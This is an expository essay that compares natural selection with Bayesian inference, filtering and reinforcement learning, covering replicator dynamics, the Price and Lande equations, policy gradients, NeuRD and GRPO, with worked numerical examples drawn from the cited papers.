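The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known game with a dominant strategy. Suppose a player earns 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Defecting always earns more, so selection on average payoffs favours it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this with another fitness function, based on the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities, which has a Bayesian reading in every game. When the opponent cooperates two-thirds of the time, defection has an average payoff of 3.67 and cooperation has 2, but cooperation's logarithmic fitness is higher by 1.91, so cooperation spreads. This happens because the Bayesian reading treats payoffs as counts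 of opponent actions that a strategy predicts, and a prediction of more events is less probable. The same mechanism eliminates cooperation in games where it is the dominant strategy, so they warn against treating the Bayesian version as better. A game with a dominant strategy can be given a Bayesian reading only by changing its outcome.

### Mutation as prediction

In the replicator equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero however fit it would have been, because zero times any fitness is zero. Likewise, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at zero. Evolution differs from both equations because mutation introduces types that were absent.

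In *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, Akyıldız (2017) shows that mutation also has a Bayesian counterpart, the prediction step in a hidden Markov model, which is a standard way of following something that changes over time and can only be observed indirectly. Suppose the factory line has a 10% chance of switching to the other machine before each new item. After the first defective item, the inspector's probabilities were 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Allowing for a switch, the probability of A for the next item is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. In a population where 10% of each type's offspring mutate into the other type, the share of type A would fall from 0.75 to 0.70 in the same way. If mutation comes before selection, the result corresponds to the inspector's belief just after seeing an item, which engineers call filtering.

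Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, says that the Bayesian analogy "breaks down" when mutation enters. This seems too strong, since his own equations split each generation into a Bayesian update and a mutation step, though the combined step is no longer Bayes' rule alone. He also shows how mutation changes average fitness. In the example, selection raises the average from 1.2 to 1.5, and this increase of 0.3 equals the variance in fitness (0.36) divided by the old average. Mutation then adds another 0.1, because the less fit type is still more common and more of its offspring mutate. These two increases are the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation with fitness itself as the trait.

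Mutation also weakens the effect of past selection on a population. If B remains three times as fit as A for 20 generations without mutation, the odds on B reach about 390 million to one. If the environment then reverses and A becomes three times as fit, the types take 18 generations to become equally common. With 10% mutation, B's share levels off at about 86% and falls to 39% two generations after a reversal. Akyıldız concludes that evolution works more like a tracking algorithm than a learning one, because only the recent past may matter to the present population. A forecaster would set the 10% to match how often the line switches, but in a population it is the rate of copying errors, which the equation does not require to suit the environment.

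The match also holds in continuous time. In *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, Pathiraja and Wacker (2025) consider a trait that can take any value and a quantity that drifts continuously, like the position of a vehicle tracked through noisy readings. A trait's fitness is minus half the squared gap between the reading it would produce and the actual one, divided by the noise variance. With a noise variance of 1 and a reading of 5, a trait that would produce 4 has a fitness of −0.5, and one that would produce 2 has −4.5. Biologists use a similar function when fitness peaks at one trait value and falls on either side. Pathiraja and Wacker approximate the noisy record by short straight segments and prove that, as the segments shrink, the population's distribution converges to that of the ideal Bayesian filter. The equivalence therefore holds in the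 limit, whereas the discrete formulas match exactly.

Pathiraja and Wacker then let fitness depend on the population, so that individuals gain by resembling the average or by differing from it. This breaks the exact match with the ideal filter, and the result instead resembles adjusted filters, in which engineers deliberately overstate the uncertainty to allow for errors in the model. When the filter's model of the moving quantity had an unknown bias, infinitely many settings gave the lowest long-run error. Exactly one of them also gave the correct uncertainty, and in most cases that setting made fitness depend on the population, so this dependence can be an advantage.

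Real populations are finite, so chance can remove a type that selection favours. Szathmáry, Santos and Czégel (2025) start from an equivalence between selection in finite populations and particle filtering, a method that represents a probability distribution by a limited number of samples and copies the samples that fit the data best. If the population in the first example had only ten members, nine A and one B, each of the next ten members would have a 25% chance of being a B, because B is three times as fit. There would still be about a 6% chance of getting no B at all. This chance effect is called genetic drift in biology and sampling error in statistics.

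### Groups as a hierarchy of hypotheses

So far each hypothesis has been a single type. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry, 2019) extends the match to populations divided into groups. Each hypothesis is now a combination of type and group, such as "an altruist in group X", and its prior probability is the share of individuals who fit that description. Suppose there are two groups, and altruists are less fit than their selfish neighbours in both, but everyone does better in the group with more altruists.

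| Individuals | Share before | Fitness | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruists in X | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| Selfish in X | 0.1 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Altruists in Y | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Selfish in Y | 0.4 | 1 | 0.32 |

Altruists fall from 80% to 75% of group X and from 20% to 11% of group Y, yet they rise from 50% to 52% of the whole population because X grows much faster than Y. A doctor could do the same calculation for a patient who comes from town X or town Y and has one of two strains of a disease. If the prior probabilities of the four combinations of town and strain are the shares in the table, and a symptom has probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 in the four cases, then the posterior probabilities given the symptom are the numbers in the last column.

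A group's fitness is the average fitness of its members, here 1.6 for X and 0.9 for Y. From these two numbers alone, Bayes' rule moves X's share from 0.5 to 0.64, which matches the table. If everyone in X had a fitness of 1.6 and everyone in Y had 0.9, the mix inside each group would not change. Czégel and colleagues call the lower level "frozen" in that case. For the doctor, the equivalent is a symptom that depends only on the town, and so gives no further information about the strain once the town is known. A frozen level corresponds to parts that have lost the ability to reproduce independently, such as cells that depend entirely on the success of the body.

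Czégel and colleagues' boldest proposal is that the major transitions in evolution, when things that used to reproduce separately combined into a new individual, as single cells did in forming animals, correspond to learning the structure of a model. A statistician who does not know how many levels or variables a model needs can compare candidates by their evidence, the average probability a model gives the data over all its possible settings. This average penalises needless complexity. For example, a simple model with one setting that gives the data a probability of 0.3 beats a model with ten equally likely settings, one of which gives 0.9 and the others 0.1, because the second model averages only 0.18. In their account, evidence corresponds to average fitness, and units combine into a higher-level individual if their average fitness is greater when grouped.

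The weak point is the assumption that selection favors whichever arrangement has the highest average fitness. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where payoffs are numbers of offspring, a population of cooperators averages 3, but a defector among them gets 5. Selection therefore takes the population to universal defection, where the average is 1. A statistician comparing evidence would choose the arrangement that averages 3. Czégel and colleagues acknowledge that something has to keep the parts' interests aligned and that their description of transitions leaves out many details.

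We also learn less about units of selection from the scheme than its vocabulary suggests. The analyst chooses the levels and groups in advance, and the arithmetic works for any grouping, as it does with the Price equation. Even the "frozen" condition does not identify a real unit, because if we sorted individuals by how many offspring they turned out to have, every group would be frozen.

Another limitation is that groups are counted by the individuals in them. A colony of 100 cells doubles its abundance whether it grows into one colony of 200 or produces two colonies of 100. Only in the second case has the colony reproduced, and many biologists would say that only this kind of success can make colonies evolve as individuals. Czégel and colleagues allow a colony to carry heritable information of its own beyond its composition, which they regard as the step towards a new individual, but they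 do not model the origin of that information.

### Whether selection is inference

In *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, Campbell (2016) argues that natural selection is Bayesian inference, not just similar to it. He defines Bayesian inference as any process that involves a Bayesian update, and natural selection updates the shares of competing versions of a gene by Bayes' rule. The versions are the hypotheses, and the evidence is the proportion of each trait that reaches the next generation. Campbell suggests that people resist this conclusion because they think only human minds make inferences.

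Campbell's definition of inference is broad enough to include radioactive decay. Suppose a lump of material is 90% a radioactive isotope, two-thirds of which decays every hour, and 10% a stable one. After an hour, 0.3 and 0.1 of the original amount are left, so the isotopes' shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the same as in the first example. Campbell might accept that this is inference, since he extends the idea to quantum physics. But then calling selection inference means only that shares change in proportion to some factor, which is already in the replicator equation. Iacovacci makes a similar objection and points out that Shalizi stated the relation in the other direction, with Bayesian updating following the replicator equation.

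Bayes' rule can be true of selection without the population inferring anything. In the 1870s Francis Galton built a device in which beads, standing for the traits of a parent generation, fell past a partition shaped like a fitness curve. Some beads dropped out of sight, and the rest showed the traits of the survivors. Campbell reports that statisticians now use the device to teach Bayes' theorem. It works because the share of each trait among the surviving beads is also the probability that a surviving bead, picked at random, has that trait. Someone looking at the beads could infer that probability, but the process that sorts them involves no inference.

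The case for treating selection as inference is stronger when fitness depends on how well a type fits the odds in its environment, as with the seeds. *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes organisms that live by extracting energy from a fluctuating part of their surroundings, and each organism in effect assigns probabilities to the states of that part. If an organism's growth relative to the population equals its efficiency at turning free energy into work, divided by the temperature, the population as a whole updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. *Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp, 2025) goes further and defines fitness as the likelihood, partly to avoid the circularity of defining it as reproductive success. This makes the match with Bayes' rule true by definition, but leaves open which real populations meet the definition. Type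 R's advantage in producing more seeds of both kinds is ordinary natural selection and doesn't depend on predicting the weather.

Whether a particular case of selection amounts to inference depends on where the fitness differences come from, so it can't be determined from the update rule alone. Frank was sceptical for a practical reason. In a 2012 passage that Campbell quotes, he accepts that the equations match but says the analogy "has never developed into a coherent framework" that helped people understand selection. Shalizi's theorems and the work on filtering are useful, but so far they have mostly benefited statistics.

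Iacovacci proposes that evolution is causal inference, with each mutation as a natural experiment in which the parent is the control and the mutant offspring is the treated subject. This gives biologists a way to estimate a mutation's effect by comparing parents with their mutant offspring under the same conditions, provided that individuals do not affect one another's fitness. As a claim about what evolution itself does, it has the same weakness as Campbell's, because selection makes fitter offspring more common without anyone estimating the mutation's effect.

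All these versions need several hypotheses at once, because the hypotheses are the population. A single hypothesis has probability 1 before and after any evidence. A particle filter with one particle has the same problem and can change only through its prediction step. SGD also holds only one weight vector at a time, so it has no other to shift credence to. (Noisy SGD can behave like a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, but that concerns where a run is likely to end up.) The match would apply if someone trained 100 networks and reweighted them by how well each predicted new data, much as in the talk that gave Shalizi the idea. The population would then be the 100 networks, and the equation would not describe selection inside any one of them.

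## Reinforcement learning as selection among actions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each one, and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought high rewards. Its policy is the set of probabilities of taking each action. These probabilities add up to 1, as the shares of types in a population do, so raising one lowers others. SGD holds only one weight vector, but the policy those weights produce can contain many competing actions. The learning rule determines how closely the actions behave like types under selection, with reward as their fitness.

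### Multiplicative weights

The closest match is a rule that computer scientists call multiplicative weights, or Hedge. In the form that *On incremental deployability* (2018) uses, the probability πᵢ of an action becomes

πᵢ′ = πᵢ exp(αrᵢ) / Σ πⱼ exp(αrⱼ)

where rᵢ is the action's reward and α is the learning rate. If we define the action's fitness as exp(αrᵢ), the denominator is the average fitness and the formula is the discrete replicator equation. This is a case of two processes with the same update rule.

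Suppose action A earns 1 and action B earns 0, and the learner starts with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. With α = 0.1, A's fitness is 1.105 and B's is 1, so A's probability rises to 0.01104 after one step. Each step multiplies the odds of A by 1.105, and the two actions become equally likely after about 46 steps.

The same formula gives Bayes' rule when the number in the exponent is a log-likelihood. Genewein and Braun (2016), in *Bio-inspired feedback-circuit implementation of discrete, free energy optimizing, winner-take-all computations*, use it for both perception and choice. They also describe each step as choosing the new probabilities that maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old ones. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by the learning rate α, so a small α keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones.

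*Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) shows that the steps approach the continuous replicator equation as α shrinks. Each probability then changes at the rate πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. For action A, this rate is 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0099 per unit of time.

One theorem that applies in both fields concerns regret, the total reward a learner missed by not choosing the single best action throughout. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the regret of multiplicative weights over T rounds grows no faster than the square root of T with a suitable learning rate, so the regret per round shrinks to zero. The reason is easy to see in a population. If 100 types start out equally common, the whole population is always at least as large as the descendants of its best type, so it must have grown by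 at least a hundredth of that type's growth factor, whatever the order of good and bad years. Theorists have also applied multiplicative weights to the versions of a gene in a sexually reproducing population.

### Learning from one action at a time

Multiplicative weights needs the reward of every action at every step, even those the learner did not take. Usually a learner observes only the reward of the action it took. The economist John Cross proposed a rule that uses only this reward. After an action earns a reward u between 0 and 1, its probability moves a fraction αu of the way to 1, and every other probability shrinks by the same fraction.

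With α = 0.1 and the same two actions, the learner picks A 1% of the time, which raises A's probability from 0.01 to 0.109. The other 99% of the time it picks B, gets no reward and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The average change in A's probability is 0.01 × 0.099 = 0.00099, which is α times the replicator rate of 0.0099. The average change equals α times the replicator rate for any number of actions. πᵢ rises by αrᵢ(1 − πᵢ) when the learner picks action i, which happens with probability πᵢ, and falls by αrⱼπᵢ when it picks another action j, so its average change is απᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

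The average is exact for any α, but a single learner's path is much more jagged than the replicator equation's smooth curve. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (1997), Börgers and Sarin proved that the path converges to the curve as the steps become small and frequent. They started from a theory of learning that Bush and Mosteller had published in the 1950s, and presented the result as a "non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory". The working-paper version also treats cases outside the main conditions, where a second effect appears, "probability matching", the tendency to choose an action about as often as it pays off.

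The convergence holds over any fixed stretch of time but can fail in the long run. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner stops changing once an action's probability reaches 0 or 1. The learner can also settle on the wrong action, since any positive reward strengthens whichever action it just took. If A earns 1 and B earns 0.5, a learner that starts with even odds and happens to pick B first raises B's probability to 0.525, and an unlucky run of such choices can eliminate A. This corresponds to genetic drift eliminating a fitter variant, and smaller learning steps make it rarer, as larger populations do in biology.

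Other learning rules lead to the same equation. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes several, including some in which the learner keeps a running score for each action. Garrido-Merchán reports the limit for a version of Q-learning in which the learner estimates each action's value and a "temperature" sets how much it experiments. This limit is the replicator equation plus a term that pushes the probabilities towards equality, much as mutation does, though the term cannot bring back an action whose probability is exactly zero. At a temperature of 0.5, a learner facing rewards of 1 and 0 ends up choosing the better action 88% of the time.

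### The extra factor in the policy gradient

Engineers more often train a policy by gradient ascent on expected reward. In the simplest case the program stores a table with one adjustable number per action, the logit yᵢ, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

πᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σ exp(yⱼ)

Raising yᵢ slightly raises πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers each other probability πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. The rewards of the other actions contribute r̄ − πᵢrᵢ to the average, so the slope of expected reward is

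∂r̄/∂yᵢ = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)rᵢ − πᵢ(r̄ − πᵢrᵢ) = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The right-hand side has the same form as in the replicator equation, but it is the rate of change of a logit, not a probability. Each probability πᵢ changes at a rate equal to πᵢ times the difference between its logit's rate of change and the average rate under the policy. The policy would follow the replicator equation if each logit changed at the rate rᵢ − r̄. The plain policy gradient multiplies this rate by πᵢ, so the logit of a rare action changes slowly.

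In the example, the plain gradient raises A's logit at 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and lowers B's at the same rate, so the gap between them changes at 0.0198. A's probability therefore grows at 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.0198, or about 0.0002, which is roughly 50 times slower than the 0.0099 given by the replicator equation. The difference narrows as A becomes more common, and at even odds the plain gradient is half as fast as the replicator equation. A needs about 4.6 units of time to reach even odds under the replicator equation and about 54 under the plain gradient.

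The natural gradient removes the extra factor. It measures step length by how much the probability distribution changes, while the plain gradient uses how far the logits move. The two measures differ most for rare actions. Adding 0.1 to a logit raises a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but one of 0.01 by only about 0.001. The natural gradient is the plain gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for softmax has πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) on its diagonal and −πᵢπⱼ elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by the vector with entries rᵢ − r̄ gives the plain gradient, πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). The natural gradient is therefore rᵢ − r̄, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly.

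The plain gradient also differs from selection in favoring the more probable of two equally good actions. Suppose two actions both earn 1 and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, while a third earns 0 and has the remaining 0.2. Under the replicator equation, the first is always three times as likely as the second, because they are equally fit. Under the plain gradient, their logits rise at rates of 0.12 and 0.04, so the first pulls further ahead. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that this happens whenever two of the best actions start with unequal probabilities. They also prove that every suboptimal action eventually dies out, as it does under selection.

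The plain gradient also follows a replicator equation if an action's fitness is defined as πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) rather than as the reward itself. The equivalence is informative when fitness is the reward, but not in this case, because some definition of fitness will fit any change in shares.

### Neural Replicator Dynamics

In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) tried to extend the replicator equation to neural networks. They began with a case in which the plain gradient fails. The learner plays matching pennies, where it wins a round by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the plain gradient had made tails improbable, so it was slow to bring tails back, and its regret grew with the length of the game. Adding a third action that always lost made the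 regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The regret of multiplicative weights stayed nearly constant.

NeuRD, the remedy proposed by Hennes and colleagues, changes one line of the plain policy gradient program. It adjusts each logit by the action's advantage, its expected reward minus the average, without multiplying by the action's probability. With a table of logits for a single situation, this is identical to multiplicative weights. Hennes and colleagues tested NeuRD with small neural networks on two simplified forms of poker and the card game Goofspiel, reversing the sign of the rewards partway through. It approached equilibrium play faster than the plain gradient in all three games.

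When a learner samples its actions, it must divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it to avoid a bias against rare actions. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the plain gradient also multiplies by this probability, which cancels the division. NeuRD does not. With the two actions, picking A once moves the gap between the logits by 100 times the learning rate under NeuRD and by about 2 times under the plain gradient. The average changes are 1 and 0.02 times the learning rate, so NeuRD is faster on average but makes much larger jumps. Morrill and colleagues proposed an intermediate rule that caps the correction for rare actions.

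The replicator equation causes another problem when two learners play a game such as rock-paper-scissors against each other, because their policies circle the equilibrium without settling on it. A successor method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, subtracts a penalty from the reward for each action that has become more likely than in a fixed reference policy. *NashDreamer* (2026) gives the penalty as a constant times log(π/π_ref), and adds the opponent's penalty to the player's own reward. If the constant is 0.2, an action whose probability has risen from 0.3 in the reference policy to 0.6 loses 0.14 in reward. Replacing the reference with the current policy from time to time makes the method converge to an equilibrium.

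Garrido-Merchán credits this mechanism for the performance of DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. According to *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), the mechanism works surprisingly well there even though the convergence results concern other ways of representing a strategy. Engineers seem to have kept the replicator term where it helped and changed the dynamics elsewhere.

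### Why shared weights break the match

In a table, each logit can move without affecting the others. A neural network computes all its logits from the same weights, so a change that raises one usually shifts others too. If gⱼ is the push that a learning rule would give to logit j in a table, a small gradient step on the weights moves logit i at the rate

Σ Kᵢⱼ gⱼ

where Kᵢⱼ measures how far the weights that influence logit i also influence logit j. It is the sum, over all weights, of the product of the two logits' slopes. In a table, Kᵢⱼ is 1 when i and j are the same and 0 otherwise.

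Suppose action A earns 1 while B and C earn 0, and the learner uses NeuRD. The average reward is 0.2, and subtracting it from each reward gives pushes of 0.8 for A and −0.2 for both B and C. Let K be the same as in the tabular case, except that A and B overlap by 0.5.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Rate of change, table | Rate of change, shared weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 1 | +0.16 | +0.128 |
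| B | 0.2 | 0 | −0.04 | +0.028 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.156 |

B becomes more likely even though it earns nothing, because raising A's logit also raises B's. C also earns nothing, but it becomes less likely. Under the replicator equation, a type with below-average fitness always loses share. In a learner with shared weights, an action with below-average reward can gain probability at any step. Programmers share weights so that the network can apply what it learns about one action to similar ones.

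NeuRD does not restore the match, because it applies the natural gradient only to the logits and uses ordinary gradients for the weights beneath them. A natural gradient over all the weights would undo the overlap if the network could move every logit independently, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row for every weight. The weights also connect different situations, so rewards in one can change behaviour in others where no reward was earned. This does not happen in a table with a separate row for each situation.

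### Rewarded samples from a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Developers often fine-tune these models with GRPO, a method from the company DeepSeek. As *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt and an automatic checker scores them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. If one response in a group of four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the rest get −0.58. If two are correct, they get 1 each.

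The group looks much more like a population than a mini-batch of training examples does. Its members are the model's own outputs, which exist together, differ, and are scored relative to one another. *A Brief Overview* (2026) points out a weakness of this method: if the responses to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Natural selection likewise requires variation in fitness.

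Inheritance is less direct, because the program discards the responses after the update and none of them is a parent of the next group. Only the change in the weights lasts, and it makes successful responses, and others that the network treats as similar, more likely to appear again. The update therefore changes the shares of possible responses in the network's distribution, and each group is a small sample from that distribution.

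When a policy learns from small samples, chance can eliminate equally good actions, much as genetic drift eliminates equally fit types from a finite population. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a policy with GRPO in a controlled setting with three equally correct answers. Even when all three started out equally likely, one appeared more often by chance, training reinforced it, and the policy collapsed onto it. The expected push on an answer with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.01. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in only about one in 125 groups of eight samples, so it almost never has a chance to recover. Under genetic drift, by contrast, being common gives a neutral type no advantage on average.

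Losing variety can matter even when accuracy improves. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 problems. With ten attempts at each, it would solve about 97. If training makes it certain to solve 60 and unable to solve the rest, its accuracy on a single attempt doubles, but it solves only 60 even with ten attempts. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* cites recent work in which GRPO similarly lowered the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

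Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on a mixture of two characters, "Alice" and "Bob", which makes the competing types easy to see. The characters saw the same multiple-choice questions, labelled either A or B. Alice answered the questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model replied as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. The model came to reply as Alice every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to 0, although it never received a reward or a penalty on a B question.

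The choice of character determined the answers to both kinds of question, so selecting Alice for her A answers also selected her refusals on B questions. A table with separate rows for A and B questions would have left the B answers unchanged. The same happened with twenty characters, each of which answered questions carrying three of six possible labels. Training on three labels selected the one character that answered all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero.

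Selection among ready-made policies describes these results well, and in the simplified mathematical version the characters' shares follow the softmax gradient exactly. But the experimenters created the characters, named them and made each one consistent. An ordinary language model may not contain such separable patterns. If it doesn't, reinforcement learning would reshape its behaviour instead of selecting among existing versions of it.

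### Behavioural selection within one animal

Psychologists have long compared learning with natural selection. B. F. Skinner regarded both as "selection by consequences". Others have objected that the comparison is misleading because the mechanisms of learning are products of natural selection. William Baum applied the Price equation to learning by treating an animal's behaviours as the population, but he did not fully explain how one behaviour produces another. Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, argues that behaviours, unlike individuals, do not live, reproduce or die.

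Borgstede's own model, developed with Frank Eggert, keeps the animal as the unit that has fitness and uses the two-level form of the Price equation. Individual animals take the place of groups, and the members of each "group" are episodes in one animal's life, such as successive foraging trips. An animal that survives counts as its own offspring. Applied inside animal i, the equation gives

wᵢΔbᵢ = Cov(wᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ) + E(wᵢⱼΔbᵢⱼ)

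where bᵢⱼ is the time spent on an activity in episode j. A single foraging trip has no fitness of its own, though. Borgstede therefore replaces wᵢⱼ with a prediction from something that varies between episodes and is associated with fitness, such as the amount of food found. If p is the predictor and β is the slope of fitness against it across the whole population, the result is the covariance-based law of effect:

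wᵢΔbᵢ = β Cov(pᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ) + δ

The last term, δ, covers all change not due to selection. On this account, a reinforcer is anything that predicts fitness and that the animal's behaviour can affect.

Suppose a bird makes three trips, spending 20, 30 and 40 minutes at one of two feeding sites and finding 10, 12 and 14 items of food across both sites. The covariance between time and food is 13.3. If each item adds 0.03 to expected fitness and the bird's fitness is 1, the average time at that site should rise by 0.4 minutes. The covariance also equals the slope of food against time (0.2 items per minute) multiplied by the variance in time (66.7). A bird that spent 30 minutes there on every trip would therefore learn nothing, because the variance would be zero. The average time also stops changing when shifting time between the sites no longer brings more food. In *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*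 (Borgstede, 2021), this point coincides with the matching law when the two sites have the same kind of food. The matching law is an established finding that animals divide their time in proportion to the rewards they obtain.

The first version of the model assumed that all individuals were alike apart from their behaviour. The 2024 version divides the population into classes, which may be ages, sexes or locations, and weights each class by its reproductive value, the relative contribution that one of its members makes to the future population. For an animal in class x the law becomes

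wᵢΔbᵢ = Σ vᵧβₓᵧ Cov(pᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ) + δ

where vᵧ is the reproductive value of class y and βₓᵧ is the effect of the predictor on the number of descendants, including the animal itself, that end up in class y. Suppose adults have a reproductive value of 0.7 and juveniles 0.3. If an item of food raises a juvenile's chance of becoming an adult by 0.02 and its chance of surviving as a juvenile by 0.01, the weighted sum is 0.017. If it raises an adult's chance of survival by 0.01, the sum is 0.007. The same food should then change a juvenile's behaviour more than twice as much as an adult's, if their experience and fitness are otherwise equal.

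Like the Price equation it comes from, the law is true by definition, and Borgstede notes that applying it requires further assumptions about the particular learning situation. The substantive claim is that real animals' behaviour changes mostly in the direction of the covariance. Borgstede argues that a mechanism that moved behaviour in that direction would raise the animal's fitness on average, so natural selection should favour it. This makes the claim plausible but does not show that any particular species learns this way.

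The evidence so far consists mainly of known findings that the model can reproduce with suitable added assumptions. It can account for animals that divide their time more evenly, or less evenly, than the matching law predicts. It can also account for blocking, in which a rat that has learned that a tone predicts a shock learns little about a light that later appears together with the tone. In the model, a predictor that adds no information has a slope of zero and so has no effect. In *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, de Haan and Simon (2024) use blocking to argue that the model explains learning better than the older idea that rewards strengthen a response, which they consider circular. They regard this as a theoretical dispute that experiments cannot settle. Experiments could test the law's numerical predictions, but this would require estimating β from survival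 or reproduction before measuring how much the animals learn.

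## Selection as gradient ascent on fitness

Price wrote the selection term as the slope of fitness against a trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. This looks like a step of gradient ascent (gradient descent with the sign reversed), with the variance in place of the learning rate. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande extended the idea to many traits at once in the 1970s, and biologists still use his equation to predict how populations respond to selection.

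### Lande's equation

Suppose a trait follows a normal distribution with mean z̄ and variance V. An individual with trait value z has W(z) offspring, and the population average is W̄. If offspring match their parents on average, the Price equation reduces to Δz̄ = Cov(W, z)/W̄.

To turn the covariance into a gradient, imagine sliding the whole bell curve slightly to the right. Its height at any point z changes at a rate of (z − z̄)/V times the current height, so average fitness changes at the rate

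dW̄/dz̄ = E[W(z)(z − z̄)]/V = Cov(W, z)/V

The slope of W̄ divided by W̄ is the slope of its logarithm, which gives Lande's equation for one trait:

Δz̄ = V × d ln W̄/dz̄

With several traits, a matrix G takes the place of V. It lists the genetic variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair. The slopes form a list, β, with one entry per trait:

Δz̄ = Gβ, where β = ∇ ln W̄

*Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a review, calls this the "key theoretical tool" for studying how traits evolve. G includes only the variation that parents pass on. If half the variance in height is heritable and the people who become parents are 2 cm taller than average, their children will be about 1 cm taller than average.

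The covariances in G can turn the response away from the direction in which fitness rises fastest. Suppose the legs and wings of an insect each have a genetic variance of 4 mm², and their covariance is 3 mm² because many genes that lengthen legs also lengthen wings. Each extra millimetre of leg adds 0.3 to log mean fitness, and each extra millimetre of wing subtracts 0.1. The changes are

legs: 4 × 0.3 + 3 × (−0.1) = 0.9 mm

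wings: 3 × 0.3 + 4 × (−0.1) = 0.5 mm

The wings get longer even though selection favours shorter ones. The response points about 47° away from the steepest direction and raises log mean fitness by 0.22, while a step of the same length in the steepest direction would raise it by 0.33. If the covariance were 4 instead of 3, legs and wings would always change by the same amount, whatever the selection.

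*A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* measures constraint in wild red deer by comparing the selection gradient β with the predicted response. It treats the same trait in males and females as two traits and halves the predicted response, because each parent contributes half of an offspring's genes. Suppose a trait has a genetic variance of 1 in each sex and a genetic covariance of 0.9 between them, and selection favours a higher value in males (β = 0.3) and a lower one in females (β = −0.1). The female average still rises, by ½ × (−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.085.

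The derivation of Lande's equation assumes a normal distribution. According to *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013), predictions of this type depend strongly on a normal distribution of the parents' genetic values, which nobody can observe. For example, if three individuals with trait values of 1, 1 and 4 each have z² offspring, the average trait value rises by 1.67, from 2 to 3.67. Lande's equation predicts a rise of only 1.33 because it does not account for the population's skew towards one very fertile individual. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) derives the equation without assuming normality by treating fitness as linear across the range of the population, which is accurate only if that range is narrow. Lande's equation is therefore exact for normal distributions and otherwise holds only in the limit of a narrow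 range.

### Fisher's theorem and its limits

The same reasoning applies to fitness itself. In the continuous replicator equation, each type's share changes at the rate qᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where fᵢ is the type's growth rate and f̄ is the average. If the growth rates are constant, the average changes at the rate

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢqᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Var(f)

When types grow at fixed rates, the population's average growth rate rises at a rate equal to the variance in those rates. For example, if two equally common types grow at rates of 1 and 3, the variance is 1, so the average starts to rise from 2 at a rate of 1 per unit of time. The statistician Ronald Fisher published a result of this kind in 1930 as the "fundamental theorem of natural selection". Since a variance cannot be negative, the theorem seems to imply that selection always makes populations fitter.

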